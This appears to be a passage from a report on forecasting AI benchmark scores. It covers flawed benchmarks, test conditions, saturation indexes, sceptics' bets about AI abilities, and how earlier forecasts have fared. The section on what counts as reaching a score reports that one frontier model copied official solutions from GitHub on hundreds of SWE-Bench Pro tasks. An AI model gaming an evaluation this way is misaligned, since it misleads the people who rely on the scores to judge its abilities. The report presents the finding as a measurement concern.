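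Four months later Claude Fable 5 scored 95.0%, according to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming. That score allows only 25 failures, so the model must have passed at least 57 of the 82 flawed problems. It may have guessed what some of the faulty tests required. It may also have seen the answers in training, since OpenAI had warned that the benchmark was increasingly contaminated in this way. A forecaster who had built an 84% ceiling into the formula in February would have concluded that 90% was impossible.

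OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken too. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 731 public tasks and repaired or removed 480. In 141 cases, the main fault was that the tests required something the instructions never stated. For one task, two AI agents followed the instructions and reported an app's name as "Sample.app", but the test accepted only "Sample". Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4% on the 642 remaining tasks.

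Some faults make tasks easier, so counting broken tasks does not give the ceiling. Dan and colleagues found instructions that gave away the solution and tests that checked only part of the work. Repairing tasks also changes a benchmark's difficulty and slope, so a forecast for the original SWE-Bench Pro can't be applied to the second version without adjustment.

### What counts as reaching a score

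The same model can get very different scores depending on what the testers allow, such as internet access. Dan and colleagues report that one frontier model copied the official solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it had solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks, a difference of 16 percentage points on the full benchmark.

Scores also depend on inference compute, the computation a model uses while answering. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks for the UK AI Security Institute. On the five that did not test hacking, they allowed 10 to 1,000 times as many tokens as usual and up to 999 submissions per attempt. Scores on FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam and TerminalBench, a test of command-line work, kept rising well beyond the usual number of tokens. The FrontierMath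 part used only 12 problems, so its exact figures deserve little weight.

Newer models generally scored higher at large inference compute budgets, where they solved harder tasks and solved them more reliably. Giving every model the same small budget can therefore make the measured trend too shallow and the forecast dates too late for anyone willing to use more compute. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting a curve of score against inference compute instead of a single score.

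How much repeated attempts help depends on why the model fails. If every attempt at every task has an independent 25% chance of success, the model will solve about 1 − 0.75⁵, or 76%, of the tasks at least once in five tries. On the invented benchmark, that gain would equal two years of progress. But if the model always solves the same quarter of the tasks and always fails the rest, five tries still give 25%. Real benchmarks fall between these two cases. It also matters whether the model is told that an answer was wrong. McFadyen and colleagues found that such feedback helped most on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. They had removed the exam's multiple-choice questions, on which a model with feedback could have tried every option.

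*Frontier Lag* (2026) shows how far poor test conditions could lower a score. It starts with Claude Opus 4.6's score of 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified and worsens the set-up in nine steps, after which the score falls to 9.9%. The effects of only three steps were measured directly on that benchmark and the other six were estimated, so the final score is an illustration. Still, the drop is 3.6 units of log-odds, equal to more than three years of progress on the invented benchmark.

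A forecast of "90% by August 2028" needs to specify the version of the benchmark, the number of attempts, the tools and the token budget. It should also specify whether a company's unreleased models count. Otherwise, two people can agree on every result and still disagree about whether the forecast came true.

### Extrapolating one benchmark or asking forecasters

With the log-odds version of the formula, a forecaster can simply measure the rise in log-odds from the benchmark's own record scores, without estimating α and g separately. If the record was 10% in August 2024 and 25% in August 2025, the log-odds rose by 1.1 in a year, and extrapolation gives the same dates as before. If the older score was really 7%, the rise was 1.5, and correcting that three-point error moves the forecast date for reaching 90% ten months earlier, from August 2028 to October 2027.

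Extrapolating a benchmark's own scores works best when many of them fall between about 10% and 90% and come from comparable tests spread over a year or more. It is also better when the benchmark measures something unusual. If companies suddenly train hard for one kind of task, the benchmark's own scores will show it before a general index does. Ho and colleagues themselves suggest direct extrapolation where a single capability score fits a benchmark badly.

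The shared scale is more useful when a benchmark has few results. A new test may have scores from only five models, all released within a few months, which is too little data to estimate a trend over time. But if those models have a wide range of capabilities, their scores can locate the test on the scale, and the rate of progress can be estimated from years of data on other benchmarks.

Epoch AI offers a compromise, with separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. In its example, a model scores 160 on the mathematics index and 155 on the general one. The five-point difference corresponds to four or five months of progress. The choice of index therefore affects the forecast for a mathematics benchmark about as much as statistical uncertainty in the pace of progress affects the forecast for a target a year or two away.

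Human forecasters are most useful where both calculations fail, especially when every model scores near zero. They can consider a planned model, a known fault in the test or a company's decision to work on a particular skill. The forecast in Humanity's Last Exam at its launch, for example, proved only slightly early, and a curve fitted to the launch scores could hardly have done better. But judgement is hard to check until the date arrives, whereas anyone can inspect and change a formula's inputs. Where some scores exist, it seems best to calculate a date first and then ask forecasters for reasons to move it.

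### Which benchmarks saturate

For a new test with no useful scores, past benchmarks give a rough base rate. Akhtar and colleagues studied 60 language benchmarks using a saturation index, e^(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores divided by the standard error of that gap. The index is close to 1 when chance could explain the gap and close to 0 when the models clearly differ.

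The share of saturated benchmarks was 42.9% among those less than two years old and 54.5% among those more than five years old, a difference that is not statistically significant by itself. When Akhtar and colleagues analysed many properties together, age and number of test questions had the most consistent effects, with older and smaller benchmarks more saturated. Keeping the questions private made no detectable difference, though only four of the 60 benchmarks did so. Nor did it matter whether models chose from fixed options or wrote their own answers. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age.

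Akhtar and colleagues suggest that developers gradually optimise their models for older tests. That may be true, but the gradual model predicts an effect of age even without such optimisation, because frontier models have had more time to surpass an old benchmark. The effect of benchmark size is partly built into the index, since more questions mean a smaller standard error.

Akhtar and colleagues' count of 29 saturated benchmarks also depends heavily on their decision to replace the number of questions with its square root, which they made to stop very large tests from dominating. For a test of 1,000 questions on which the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best 90%, the saturation index is 0.93 ("very high") with the square root but 0.09 ("low") with the full number. Only 18% of the 60 benchmarks fall into the same one of the five saturation categories under both methods, although their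 order is similar.

The index can be high even when the top models cluster at a low score, which Akhtar and colleagues call stagnation. The 42.9% is therefore not the chance that models will master a new benchmark within two years.

### Measuring models after a test saturates

The date formula also needs a current capability score, which is hard to estimate once the best models solve nearly everything. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) investigates whether the way a model solves easy tasks predicts its performance on hard ones. The study retrospectively covers 16 models released in late 2025 and early 2026. It counts a task as saturated if the three best models of the previous half-year had all solved it. The tested methods predict each model's capability on the harder tasks using only records of correct solutions to saturated tasks, including the models' reasoning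 and tool use.

The best method had a language model compare pairs of solutions and judge which came from the more capable model. Its mean squared error was 0.26, which is a typical error of about 0.5 units on the study's own scale. A baseline that gave every new model the average capability of the previous half-year's models had a mean squared error of 1.37, or a typical error of about 1.2 units. This baseline is easy to beat because it assumes no progress over half a year. A straight trend line would have been a harder and more relevant comparison.

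The advantage was statistically significant in programming and cybersecurity but not in mathematics or science. In programming, pairwise judging also beat the baseline for all six commercial models tested with their reasoning hidden. This is useful because companies often don't publish their models' reasoning.

The method was least accurate when the trend changed. Judges calibrated on models from late 2024 underestimated the mathematical ability of reasoning models from early 2025 by 2.1 to 3.0 units. Removing the reasoning text from the records roughly halved the mean squared error, but the error was still far higher than for ordinary models released in the same period. A forecaster relying on these judgements would have started from a capability estimate that was much too low and predicted dates that were too late.

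## What the models say about claims that AI cannot do something

A forecaster can treat a sceptical claim (a statement that AI cannot do a particular thing, or will not do it by a given date) as a very small benchmark. Once the claim specifies a task and a pass mark, it has a difficulty and a slope, and the formula that forecasts when AI will reach a benchmark score can also forecast when it will prove the claim wrong. Most sceptical claims must first be made more precise, because the people who make them rarely say what would count as success.

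### Turning a claim into a test

A test of whether AI can do something needs a task, a standard for success, a rule about tools and attempts, and a judge. In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander bet a reader called Vitor that within three years AI would master compositionality in images, the skill of arranging the parts of a picture as instructed. Alexander recalls in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* that DALL-E 2, then a new image generator, could match only the general mood of a request. According to Surge AI, a data company, a model had to get three of five prompts right by 1 June 2025, with ten tries at each. One prompt asked for pixel art of a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball.

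Allowing ten tries per prompt makes this an easy bar. If a model has a one in 15 chance of getting each picture right, independently of the others, it has about a 50% chance of passing each prompt, and therefore about a 50% chance of winning by passing at least three of the five. The table shows how much the date can change with the bar, for a task with a slope of 2 and a frontier that rises by 0.55 units a year.

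| Bar for success | Success rate needed per try | Date compared with the 50% mark |
|---|---|---|
| One success in ten tries, even chance | 7% | 2.4 years earlier |
| Success half the time | 50% | the same |
| Five passes on six exams, even chance | 74% | 0.9 years later |
| Success nine times in ten | 90% | 2.0 years later |
| Twenty passes on twenty papers, even chance | 97% | 3.0 years later |
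| Success 99 times in 100 | 99% | 4.2 years later |

Two people who agree completely about AI progress can therefore disagree by six years about when "AI can do this" becomes true. In practice, the rows based on several tries are closer to the 50% mark, because a model that fails a task once is more likely to fail it again.

Loose wording can also decide a bet. The writer Freddie deBoer bet that no occupational category in US labour statistics would lose half its jobs by February 2029. Kling points out in *AI and the Economy* that deBoer could lose without being wrong about the economy, because a tiny subcategory might shrink from 200,000 jobs to 100,000.

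The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of current AI, and the policy researcher Miles Brundage took more care over their bet on ten tasks. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* asks whether each task is feasible with modest resources, for which they suggest a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of effort. A task can count as feasible even if no company has attempted it. A panel that both men accept will decide.

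### How long a claim lasts

The next step is to place the task on the scale. The best evidence is how often several models of known capability succeed at it. Without such results, a forecaster can use the difficulty of a similar benchmark or the time the task takes a person. For example, someone might claim that AI cannot complete software projects that take a skilled person two weeks, or 80 hours. The best public models have a 50% time horizon of about 27 hours. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, models should reach a 50% success rate on these projects in about six months. If the 80% horizon is a tenth of the 50% horizon, as it was for Claude Opus 4.6, an 80% success rate is about a year and a half away. Both forecasts apply only to projects whose results a program can check.

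Suppose that a critic makes a claim when the best model succeeds 10% of the time, and that everyone accepts it as refuted at 90%. The log-odds of success then have to rise from −2.197 to 2.197, a total of 4.39:

life of the claim in years = 4.39/(α × yearly pace)

At 0.55 units a year, the claim lasts about 4 years if the slope α is 2 and 1.6 years if it is 5. At 0.69 units a year, the rate Ho and colleagues found after April 2024, it lasts 3.2 years and 1.3 years respectively. If the best model succeeds only 2% of the time when the claim starts, and progress is 0.55 units a year, the claim lasts 5.5 years for a slope of 2 and 2.2 years for a slope of 5.

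The slope depends partly on how broad the claim is. "AI can't count objects in a short story" covers tasks of similar difficulty, so the slope is high and the claim fails quickly. "AI can't do legal work" covers tasks ranging from filling in forms to arguing an appeal, so the slope is low and both sides can point to real examples for years.

Claims based on current failures tend to be short-lived because critics test the best available model and publish what it gets wrong. Marcus and Ernest Davis did this openly in their 2020 critique of GPT-3. They first tried their prompts on a game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and dropped those it answered reasonably. Some failures found this way are far beyond the model's ability, but many are only just out of reach. If the difficulties of these nearer tasks are spread evenly over the next 1.1 units, the frontier will pass half of them within a year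 and the rest within two.

Claims that AI cannot do a task should be disproved first for the tasks that are easiest for AI, so the claims not yet disproved at any time are mostly about hard tasks. These remaining claims can make scepticism look better founded than it was when all the claims were new. The tasks that are hard for AI can differ greatly from those that are hard for people. Erdil expects AI to reach human level at scientific reasoning before perception and movement, for which evolution has given people very efficient methods. A machine's failure to make coffee is therefore poor evidence that it can't prove a theorem.

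All these dates assume that the trend continues. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, compares this with assuming that a baby who has doubled in weight in four months will keep doubling until college. This is a serious objection to a forecast for 2035, but it matters less for a task just beyond what current models can do, because the trend only has to continue for another year or so.

### Claims based on a model's mistakes

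In *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, published in The Gradient in January 2020, Marcus described failures by GPT-2, then OpenAI's best-known language model. GPT-2 gave a total of five trophies when one was added to two on a table, and 24 cookies for four plates with one cookie each. It scored about 20.6% on a small benchmark Marcus had made. He concluded that systems that learn almost everything from data had so far failed to acquire reliable knowledge, despite having every advantage in data and computing. He thought it was time to consider investing in other approaches.

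Two and a half years later, Alexander (2022), in *My Bet*, gave nine of the failed prompts to an advanced version of GPT-3. It got between five and seven right, depending on how strictly one marks the answers. He also gave it six prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed in Marcus and Davis's critique, and it scored four and a half.

Part of this gain would have appeared without any progress, because GPT-2's answers, as Marcus noted, varied wildly from one trial to the next. If its true success rate on such questions was about 20%, a second attempt at nine failed prompts would have produced one or two correct answers by luck. Five to seven correct answers is still well above that. By December 2026 the best models correctly answer nearly all the prompts in *Humanity's First Exam*, a much larger collection of easy questions, on a single try. Marcus's examples of things AI can't do stayed valid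 for two to four years, roughly what the formula gives for a slope of 2.

The image bet took about as long. *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* reports that Google's Imagen 3 drew four of the five pictures correctly about two and a half years after the bet, with only four tries at each. Alexander won, but he had originally guessed that such problems would need only a few months of research. He had also declared victory too early once. In *Open Thread 390*, he reports that Vitor conceded but complained, with some justification, that Alexander had slightly changed the terms to work around the models' limitations.

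### Exams and memorised answers

The economist Bryan Caplan gave ChatGPT his autumn 2022 midterm in labour economics and marked it a D. In *AI Bet!*, he argued from a base rate, saying that at least 95% of new technologies fall far short of what was promised. He bet Matthew Barnett, a researcher then at Epoch AI, $500 that no AI would get an A on at least five of his six latest midterms by 30 January 2029. Barnett chooses the AI, which gets one attempt at each exam. Caplan marks the exams, and another economist can throw out any that were flawed or unfairly marked.

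GPT-4 came out within three months and scored 73 out of 100 on the same midterm, an A and equal to the fourth-best mark in the class. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan wrote that relying on base rates had clearly failed. He had expected a C that year and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. An AI equally likely to get an A or a B would have had only an 11% chance of five or more As in six exams, so the bet made sense given his forecast. In *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, Barnett marked the paper himself and also gave it an A, but he was not yet sure that GPT-4 could win the bet.

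Caplan first suspected that GPT-4 had been trained on his blog post, which contained the questions and model answers. This is a common explanation when a newer model passes a test that an earlier one was reported to fail, and Caplan tested it. For *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*, he gave GPT-4 an exam from a course he had never taught before. It scored 74 out of 90, the highest mark in the class.

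Although the second exam rules out simple copying from his blog, GPT-4's marks on the first still suggest that memory helped. On the first exam, it got full marks on two questions about what a named author had argued, but only 3 out of 10 on a basic supply and demand problem and 4 out of 10 on one about credit markets. But on the second, it got full marks for a cost-benefit calculation with new numbers.

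Caplan did not concede, and in 2023 he gave himself a 10–15% chance of winning by luck. The bet is still formally open in December 2026. But his original expectation of slow progress was clearly wrong, since the best models now score about 40 points above GPT-4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

Marcus also alleged contamination in the image bet, since the five prompts had been public for three years. Alexander answered that OpenAI's GPT-4o also succeeded on new prompts of about the same difficulty. Success on new examples is good evidence that a model hasn't just memorised particular solutions, but it doesn't show whether the company trained it heavily on that kind of problem. If the company did, and the model can now solve any new problem of that kind, the original claim that AI can't solve them is still false. However, the model's success is then little evidence of what it can do elsewhere.

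### Lists with a deadline

A list that its author fixes in advance makes a fairer test, because neither side can later choose which items to remember. In June 2022 Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, offered Musk a bet about the future of AI. Marcus named five things that he expected AI still to be unable to do in 2029, and he would lose if it managed three:

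- follow a new film and explain what is going on
- read a novel and reliably answer questions about it
- cook competently in an unfamiliar kitchen
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from instructions in ordinary language
- turn any proof from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check

The proof task is probably the closest to being achieved, since AI has already produced computer-checked proofs of famous theorems. Marcus and Brundage use the same task in their bet, and Davis and the mathematician Daniel Litt helped define the test as 20 successes on 20 papers. An AI would need a success rate of about 97% per paper to have an even chance of passing, so a few spectacular results aren't enough. Reading a novel also looks within reach.

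Whether AI can do the coding task depends on how strictly the judge reads "bug-free". In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, Luu reports that AI can build a new text search engine, including its own compiler, with minutes of human time. He estimates that the wider project, which also sped up an existing search program, would once have cost more than a million dollars. But Luu is an expert programmer, and the task allows for instructions from a non-expert.

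In May 2026, Marcus still listed discussing an unseen two-hour film among the things that the best models could not be assumed to do. Kwa's estimate of a two-minute horizon for making coffee suggests that the kitchen claim is holding up well. To win, Marcus needs AI to remain unable to do two more tasks besides the kitchen one until 2029. He seems more likely than not to lose because of the text-based items.

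The bet with Brundage, from December 2024, has a higher bar. AI must be able to do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. Marcus and Brundage left out the kitchen so that the result would not depend on advances in hardware. They kept the other four tasks from the earlier list and added six:

- obituaries of *New York Times* quality, free of invention
- legal briefs that cite no imaginary cases
- learning almost any new video game within hours
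- a Pulitzer-calibre book
- an Oscar-calibre screenplay
- a Nobel-calibre scientific discovery

If Marcus wins, Brundage gives $20,000 to charity, and if Brundage wins, Marcus gives $2,000. As an ordinary bet, this is worth taking for Brundage only if he is at least 91% confident of winning.

Brundage can still win if AI fails two of the ten tasks, but if those two are the book and the screenplay, it must succeed at all eight others. Even at 90% each, his chance would be only 43% if the results were independent, and somewhat higher if the tasks tend to succeed or fail together. The judges also have to decide whether solving a great mathematical problem counts as a Nobel-calibre discovery, and whether the AI did it with little or no human involvement. An early forecast on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* put Marcus's chance at 83%. Another forecast on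 the site put the chance of AI managing more than two of Marcus's proposed achievements before 2030 at 96%. The two forecasts are compatible because Brundage needs AI to complete most of a hard list, while the second forecast requires only part of an easier one.

Marcus and Brundage describe four of their ten tasks, including following a film, as things one might expect of ordinary adults, and four others, including converting proofs, as at the limit of the best human performance. If AI can convert proofs before it can follow a film, as seems likely, that will be another sign that how hard tasks are for people is a poor guide to the order in which AI will master them.

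In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* (2022), Barnett himself took the sceptical side. He and Tamay Besiroglu bet at even odds that no more than one of several milestones would occur by the start of 2026. The milestones ranged from an AI scoring more than 80% on every subject in MMLU to a robot unloading a dishwasher without breaking anything. Barnett conceded about a year later, with nearly three years to go. In a comment quoted in *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, he explained that he had not realised that extrapolating past trends already predicted a loss. This is the clearest case of a sceptical claim that could have been rejected by extrapolating trends on the day it was published.

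### The claim that progress has stopped

Ed Zitron, a writer and prominent critic of the AI industry, makes much broader claims. In December 2024 he wrote that generative AI products had been "trapped in amber for over a year". In January 2026 he said the models were basically the same as a year earlier. Luu, a programmer who has also audited the forecasts of famous futurists, checked Zitron's record in 2026.

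Luu asked ChatGPT for a list of Zitron's predictions, with no preference for right or wrong ones, and read the posts it linked to. He excluded predictions that could not be proved wrong and those that were bound to be true. He judged nearly all the predictions that had come due to be wrong. One was that hallucination, in which models state false things as fact, would not be reduced any further, which would have capped AI at its 2024 level. Another was that Google's target of 500 million users for its Gemini assistant by the end of 2025 was absurd, but Google reached 750 million.

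Claims that progress has stopped are easy to check on a capability scale. METR's 50% horizon for the best model rose from about an hour in February 2025 to more than five hours in November, though Zitron described that year as one of no change. Luu considers METR's chart misleading and thinks many well-known tests have flaws. He doesn't rely on such figures, so his verdict is somewhat independent of these scales.

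Luu did the audit largely alone, expects it to contain several errors, and has corrected one after a reader objected. He is openly contemptuous of Zitron's reasoning, but he defended Zitron on one point. A Reddit user had listed the collapse of OpenAI within 12 to 24 months as a failed prediction, and Luu found that Zitron had written that the company would either collapse or raise a lot more money. OpenAI raised the money, but Luu did not score the prediction. He considered it nearly empty because a company that loses money has few other choices.

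*How Accurate Have Ed Zitron's Predictions Been?* notes that Luu's list of errors runs to November 2025, and that most of the predictions after that are open or impossible to refute. Zitron had written that attaching dates to things wasn't very useful. But without a date, the prediction that "progress will stop" can never be proved wrong, because progress could still stop later.

### Claims that have held

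Some sceptical claims with dates have proved correct. In 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025. Marcus bet against this in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*, and an investor offered to raise the stake to $10 million. Marcus was right, because at the end of 2025 the best models still failed at long projects, many visual tasks and nearly all physical work.

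The gradual model would also have supported Marcus's position here. The claim that AI can't do a particular task becomes false when models reach that task's difficulty, but the claim that AI can't do everything a person can becomes false only when they reach the hardest task on the whole list. The second claim is therefore much safer for a sceptic to make. Many optimists have made the opposite mistake of taking success at one impressive task as a sign that the rest would soon follow.

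Self-driving cars are the standard example. *The AI Progress Paradox*, a 2023 essay, lists situations that engineers discovered only once the cars were on real roads, such as people disabling cars by putting traffic cones on their hoods, and a car driving into wet concrete. In the model's terms, forecasters had measured ordinary driving and underestimated how far up the scale the rarest situations were.

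### Claims that no trend can date

A capability trend can't predict when AI will gain an ability that is said to be impossible in principle. Calling the ability impossible implies that a task requiring it is infinitely difficult, and scores of zero are consistent with that. The claim is also hard to refute when stated in general terms, because its defender can always say that the tasks AI has mastered didn't need the missing ability. It becomes testable if the defender names a task that does need it.

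Erdil bases his argument against limits in principle on the human brain rather than on scores. He says the brain performs these tasks with roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and that AI developers already have that much computing power but lack an equally good learning algorithm. If he is right, a physical system can do these tasks, but we can't infer from this when engineers will build one.

It is even harder to put a date on claims about understanding. Marcus held in 2020 that predicting the next word is different from understanding, while OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever thought that perfect prediction would amount to understanding. Both could expect the same answers to questions about trophies and cookies. In *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, Alexander quotes Marcus as granting that models had become more likely to get any given example right, but seeing no reason to think the underlying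 problem had gone away. Alexander accepts that Marcus may be right, but objects that none of the published failures were evidence for this view, since the next models got those examples right.

The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote in *Will future deep learning models with more parameters* that nobody was using GPT-3 to answer email or write articles or legal briefs, except to show how well it could imitate them. People now use language models for all three. He added that even if larger models avoided every blunder, this would not show that human language works as they do. This second claim is about the human mind, so AI benchmark scores cannot refute it.

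### Moving the goalposts

Critics accuse AI sceptics of moving the goalposts. Alexander describes a cycle in which a sceptic shows that a new model fails at simple tasks and says that these tasks require true intelligence. A larger model then does them, and the sceptics find slightly harder ones.

*The AI Progress Paradox* defends the practice of dropping a task as a test of general intelligence once AI can do it. Researchers once assumed that a machine would have to think to play good chess. Programs then won by searching through huge numbers of moves, which showed that chess could be played well without general intelligence. The essay makes the same point about GPT-4's success in an advanced school biology exam, which most people would have expected to require a lot of reasoning.

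This defence works for a definition of intelligence, but not for a prediction. Anyone who predicted that AI would not pass the exam was wrong, whatever the exam turned out to measure. Marcus's response to the image bet is closer to the right approach. In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, he grants that Alexander won on the bet's terms, but denies that five prompts are enough to settle whether AI has mastered compositionality. His objection is reasonable, since the bar was one success in ten. Anyone may propose a harder test after losing the first, provided that the first result is recorded.

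The essay also shows why a new test needs exact terms. In 2023, it described the tasks AI had mastered as ones a qualified person could finish in a few minutes without revising, and expressed doubt that larger language models would get much further. Public models now complete software tasks that take a person more than a day. The essay's broader doubt, about open-ended creative work, is harder to test because the essay didn't specify what AI would have to do to disprove it.

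### Better models or better tools

Marcus also replies that AI passes the old tests because companies have added tools. He attributes much of the recent progress to programs that run code, check results and organise the model's work, and less of it to making the models larger. He regards this as a victory for neurosymbolic AI, the combination of neural networks with explicit rules and logic that he has long recommended.

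The evidence partly supports him, since OpenAI's progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came mostly from later training and reasoning. A sceptic who said in 2022 that pure scaling would not be enough had a good case for the next three years. But later training changes the network itself, so it doesn't count as adding tools. Scores on WeirdML, which allows no outside tools, have also risen steadily.

A claim that AI can't do a task is wrong if AI can do it with tools, unless the claim excludes them. Luu remembers noticing in 2024 that a model wrote decent code if a program made it try again until the tests passed. The ceiling on performance that Zitron claimed didn't account for that kind of fix. People also do better work with a calculator or a compiler, and an employer cares whether the job gets done. Whether progress comes from tools matters more for forecasting, because progress that depends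 on automatic checking may not carry over to work that a program can't check.

### Selective memory

The sceptics' best reply may be that people remember sceptics' failed predictions and forget everyone else's, because a famous claim that AI would never do something makes a good story once AI does it. Failed promises about technology are at least as common. Luu checked futurists' predictions and found that they were generally wrong too. Ray Kurzweil's admirers credit him with 86% accuracy, but Luu's check of the same predictions gave 7%.

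The bets described here can't provide a fair failure rate either, since most drew attention for their prominent participants or surprising results. A fair rate would require a large set of dated claims from both sides, collected before anyone knew the outcomes and scored by people with no stake in them. Until such a set exists, it is better to judge a sceptical claim by how far the claimed limit is from what current models can do than by the reputation of sceptics in general.

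## How well the forecasts have done

Forecasts from a formula are the easiest to check because their predictions are unambiguous. Ho and colleagues' trend line can now be compared with more than a year of new models.

### The capability trend

Ho and colleagues fitted a line to data up to September 2024, and it slightly underpredicted progress over the following year. Every model that raised the frontier in that year, including o1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, was a reasoning model.

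A small underestimate in capability units can be a large underestimate in working time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81 in June 2024. Adding 0.352 units a year, the slope before April 2024, gives a forecast of about 2.2 for August 2025, which the conversion formula turns into a time horizon of 35 minutes. GPT-5, released that month, scored 2.65, which converts to three hours.

Adding 0.55 units a year to GPT-5's score of 2.65 gives a forecast of 3.34 for November 2026, which corresponds to a horizon of 38 hours. Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models that month. The forecast was too high by half a doubling, or about two months of progress. The 95% interval for the pace, 0.45 to 0.67 units a year, gives horizons of 24 to 66 hours, so the reported 27 hours is near the bottom of the forecast range.

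The comparison is loose because the formula comes from METR's first task suite, and Newsroom America reports that the new suite has much longer and more open-ended tasks. The result also depends on the starting point. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's original figure for GPT-5 as 137 minutes. Growth at the same rate from that figure leads to 29 hours, while growth from the later estimate of 214 minutes leads to 45 hours. The check therefore can't distinguish a pace of 0.55 from one of 0.50, but it does rule out large errors, since half the pace would have given 11 hours and double the pace about 480 hours.

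The forecast can also be checked on the Epoch Capabilities Index, without converting to hours. Growth of 0.55 units a year equals about 13 index points a year, so scores should have risen from GPT-5's 150 to about 166 by November 2026. GPT-6 Astra's score of 166 matches this, though single scores are uncertain by several points. The faster growth that Ho and colleagues found after April 2024 would have given about 171.

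The recent trend in METR's time horizons predicted later results better than the long-run trend did. In March 2025, METR's headline estimate was that the time horizon doubled every seven months. At that rate, it would grow from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one hour to about seven hours by November 2026. METR had also noted that the doubling time might have shortened to four months in 2024, which would give 32 hours by the same date. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post from early 2026, predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing budgets. METR's November results show no such slowdown.

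### What people expected

In October 2026 Todd scored human forecasts against the previous 18 months of AI progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He thinks anyone who had expected the leaders' six-month promises to take six to 18 months would have forecast pretty well.

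| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's annualised revenue, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

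His two benchmark forecasts, for FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro (which tests competitive programming), date from August 2025 or soon after. Both were higher than most people's, but within months AI had passed the scores he expected at the end of 2026. He had not expected AI to reach 97% on FrontierMath until 2030.

Todd attributes part of his error to not knowing in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the fast and slow trend lines. He had also misread small gains at low scores. After correcting both mistakes at the end of 2025, he forecast more accurately. Underestimating the pace of progress would push most of the misses in the table in the same direction, so they are not independent evidence. Not everything moved faster than expected. He and most other forecasters rightly expected no large effect on GDP or employment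 by now, and his median forecast of $225 billion for frontier AI revenue at the end of 2026 may prove too high.

Forecasts about mathematics had the largest errors. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an unsolved problem such as a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. According to Todd, AI did so in September 2026. He had estimated a 7% chance of this happening by December 2027.

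Forecasters in earlier contests had also underestimated AI progress. In one that the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt set up in 2021, they expected the best model to score about 13% by mid-2022 on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, but it scored 50%. They also underestimated the score on MMLU by about ten points. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, which Hadshar describes, brought 169 superforecasters and experts together for four months and rewarded them for persuading one another as well as for accuracy. They too underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. However, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed a 2016 survey in which 352 AI scientists predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, and judged their predictions about right overall.

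### A survey that came close

Forecasters did much better in a survey that AI Digest, a website about AI progress, ran for 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median answers of the survey's 421 participants with the actual results at the end of the year.

| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (human expert baseline = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
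| SWE-bench Verified | 55%, or 72% with o3 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2%, or 24% with o3 | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

Most participants were early in their careers and expected very capable AI soon. Half thought machines would outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Those who expected this later did slightly better on the survey, but the difference was not statistically significant. People's long-run views were evidently a poor guide to their accuracy over one year.

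Forecasts for Cybench, the hacking benchmark, missed by 1.0 in log-odds, about twice the miss on SWE-bench Verified or OSWorld. Some participants had argued that Cybench was hard without extending its past trend. Many also thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores because they would attract scrutiny. On SWE-bench Verified, forecasters expected scores to climb rapidly through the steep part of the curve. Epoch AI doubted that faulty questions explained the shortfall, because it estimated that only 5–10% of questions had errors. OpenAI's audit later found a much higher error rate.

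The revenue forecast was too low by almost half. Many participants seem to have assumed that revenue would grow two- to threefold a year, and some started from an outdated figure. Threefold growth from the corrected starting figure of $6.4 billion would have given $19.2 billion, but revenue actually grew about 4.8-fold.

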